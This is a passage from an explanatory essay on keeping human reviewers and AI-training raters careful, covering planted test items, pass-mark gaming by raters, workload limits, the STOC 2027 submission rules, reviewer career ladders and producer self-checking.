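| 40 | 36 | 95% | 2% |

With ten planted items, about a quarter of the careless raters would still get the bonus, while 40 would separate careless raters from careful ones fairly well. Liu, Cai and colleagues also recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. At five minutes each and $15 an hour, 40 planted items cost $50 in wages per rater, and the company learns only how good the rater is from the answers.

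Testing reviewers with planted errors takes much more time when the documents are long. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors in consultants' reports and a careless one catches 40 percent. The employer would need about 65 planted errors to tell them apart with 95 percent reliability. With one planted error per report and two hours per review, that takes 130 hours of reviewing. The employer must also record every planted error and remove the ones reviewers miss, or they could end up in a client's report.

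Liu, Cai and colleagues tested two kinds of planted question on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some were realistic questions chosen because their answers were certain. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common trick in surveys. For each kind, the researchers compared annotators who got every planted question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the ordinary questions when the planted questions were realistic, which suggests that realistic ones are better at identifying careful people. The study doesn't show that planting questions made anyone more careful, because the researchers grouped people by their answers to those questions.

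Raters who know the pass mark may also aim just above it, since they have no reason to do much better, and more plants make this safer. With 400 plants and the same 90 percent mark, a rater could let her accuracy slip from 95 to 93 percent and still pass about 99 percent of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when raters calculate this way, extra plants are much less valuable than ordinary statistics would suggest.

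A sliding bonus, which rises steadily with the score, reduces the problem because every extra correct answer earns something. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how far each kind of contract leaves the company short of what it could achieve if it could observe effort perfectly. With n plants, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n for a sliding one. If these rates held for small numbers, going from 25 to 100 plants would cut the shortfall by about 58 percent with a pass-or-fail bonus and 75 percent with a sliding one.

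The most obvious danger is that checkers learn to spot the planted questions. If 500 raters all get the same 40 plants, but only two or three of them see each ordinary question, raters who compare notes can soon work out which questions are planted. In the example, a careless rater who recognises half of the 40 plants passes 41 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a shortage of plants makes them easier to spot. Companies can regularly write new plants, give different people different sets and retire old ones, though this costs money. They can also use real errors that earlier checkers missed, since these look exactly like ordinary work.

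A company that plants only obvious errors will learn which checkers are paying attention, but not which ones can find a difficult mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most confused digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A company that planted only confused digits would have thought its checkers were excellent. Companies should plant several kinds of errors and report a detection rate for each.

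The answer key can also be wrong. On most of the datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tested, the reward model's answers matched those of human raters on more than 90 percent of the questions it was most certain about, so the two could still differ on up to one planted question in ten. A careful rater could lose her bonus because of the model's mistake, so she needs a way to appeal.

Some ratings have no answer key, because two careful people can prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's judgements are consistent with one another instead of comparing them with an expert's. If both raters in the example saw clear-cut questions twice and had forgotten their first answers, the careful one would give the same answer about 90 percent of the time and the careless one about 62 percent. But a lazy rater who always chooses the longer answer would look perfectly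 consistent, so companies shouldn't rely on this check alone.

### Limits on time and volume

If a team has 40 hours a week for review and each report needs four, it can review ten reports. When 15 arrive, either five must wait or each gets only two hours and 40 minutes. A workload limit forces the employer to choose openly between hiring more reviewers, accepting delays and producing less. Without a limit, the reviewers read faster to keep up, and nobody else notices.

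The best evidence for limits comes from patent examiners, who granted more applications as their time for each one shrank. The main drawback is delay, which can itself be harmful, for example when patients are waiting for scan results. The usual objection is that a cap on the number of items, like the one for Pap slides, doesn't account for differences between them. One code change may correct a spelling while another alters how a bank calculates interest. An employer could set the limit in hours per page or per risk level instead, but the Berlin experiment with circuit boards showed that even a generous allowance doesn't guarantee attention.

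Employers can also limit what producers submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for 2027. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

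Each rule discourages careless submissions. The cap gives people a reason to submit only their best papers. Publishing the names lets an embarrassing mistake damage the author's reputation even if the reviewers reject the paper. To make the video, an author must spend time learning what the paper claims, and a vague explanation shows reviewers where to look harder.

The cap hasn't kept the total down. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), showed 1,665 papers in November, about twice the 800 or so at the two previous editions. There might have been even more without the rules, but we have no comparison to test that. A cap per author does little when many more people can each write one plausible paper. Unless the committee has also doubled its reviewers, they will have about half as much time for each paper.

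The videos may still help, though an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and a fluent speaker may seem to understand more than a nervous one. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but reviewers would have to be there to ask the questions. Publishing names may also bias reviewers. The Microsoft engineers in the study by Butler and colleagues thought less of the same code when it seemed to come from a junior colleague, and reviewers who know that a famous professor wrote a proof may likewise be too lenient with it. The conference could record which papers turn out to contain serious errors and check whether the reviewers' opinions of the videos predicted them.

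The volume of work to check also depends on what employers reward. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, plus any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A researcher who expects to be judged on three papers gains little from submitting ten. A company could copy this by assessing consultants on a few reports that they must defend in person. Its managers would have to read those reports closely, which is more work than counting them.

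### Standing

The remedies that address low status directly, such as giving checkers better careers or more credit, have the weakest evidence. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether they help checkers catch more errors.

A career ladder would let a good reviewer become a senior or principal reviewer without moving into production. Its cost would be mostly senior salaries. The best arguments for it are that skilled software testers tend to leave for jobs with better prospects, and that the idea of a clear career path helped interest the Filipino students in testing. Convention 193 encourages career development in platform work, but only in one general sentence.

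The design of a career ladder for reviewers could easily undo its benefits. US patent examiners had a ladder on which each promotion brought less time per application. Promoting reviewers for the number of problems they report will produce many trivial complaints, and promoting them for speed will produce hasty approvals. Employers would do better to base promotions on the share of planted errors each reviewer catches and the number of correct items they wrongly reject.

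Crediting checkers by name is a less expensive option. A company could list reviewers in a software release or a report beside the people who wrote it, and AI companies could let raters say which models they worked on. This would make checking more visible and so easier to respect. In the closest evidence, an experiment by Chandler and Kapelner, workers were less accurate when they believed that nobody would keep their labels. But the experiment looked at whether the work was used and did not test the effect of naming the workers.

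Reviewers named on a document can also be blamed for it, which is unfair if they had no power to delay it. Employers should therefore let reviewers withhold their names, and treat a missing name as a reason to delay the document. This would also give reviewers more power over the report than they have when the company takes their approval for granted.

Rotating people between producing and checking might make them less likely to look down on checking, and it keeps up the practical knowledge that checking depends on. The decline among the Polish endoscopists after AI arrived is weak evidence for the benefit to knowledge. But rotation interrupts both kinds of work, and someone who resents a month of reviewing may do it badly. Colleagues who review one another may also go easy on each other. Few contract raters would get to rotate, since AI companies are unlikely to let someone earning $15 an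 hour spend every other month building models.

The remaining proposal is to make the producer check first. An employee who generates a report would have to open every source, confirm that it supports the sentence citing it, and sign a list of what she had verified before sending the report to a specialist. This would deal with what Greiler calls a responsibility failure and make the producer less likely to see checking as a chore for other people.

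Requiring people to check the citations in reports they produce with AI would use up some of the time that AI saves. At three minutes each, checking the 45 citations in the KPMG report on AI agents would have taken two and a quarter hours, several times as long as a skilled user needs to generate a plausible report. The check is still worthwhile if it prevents a public embarrassment, and the time comes from the person who chose to produce so much text.

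But producers can only check what they understand. An employee writing outside her field can confirm that a cited paper exists but may not notice that the analysis uses the wrong comparison. Self-checking can also become a formality, as Meta's former director of responsible innovation said of some product teams' risk assessments. And a specialist who sees a signed list may assume that someone has already read the work carefully.

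An employer could test whether the gain exceeds the loss by randomly assigning teams to the old or new procedure and planting errors in the AI's drafts before anyone reads them. It should count the errors that remain after both the producer and the specialist have finished, since a rule that makes producers more careful and specialists less careful might leave the total unchanged. It should also record the hours each spent. If the same number of errors got through but the specialists' hours fell by a third, the rule might still be worth keeping, because the specialists would have time for the reports that need them most.
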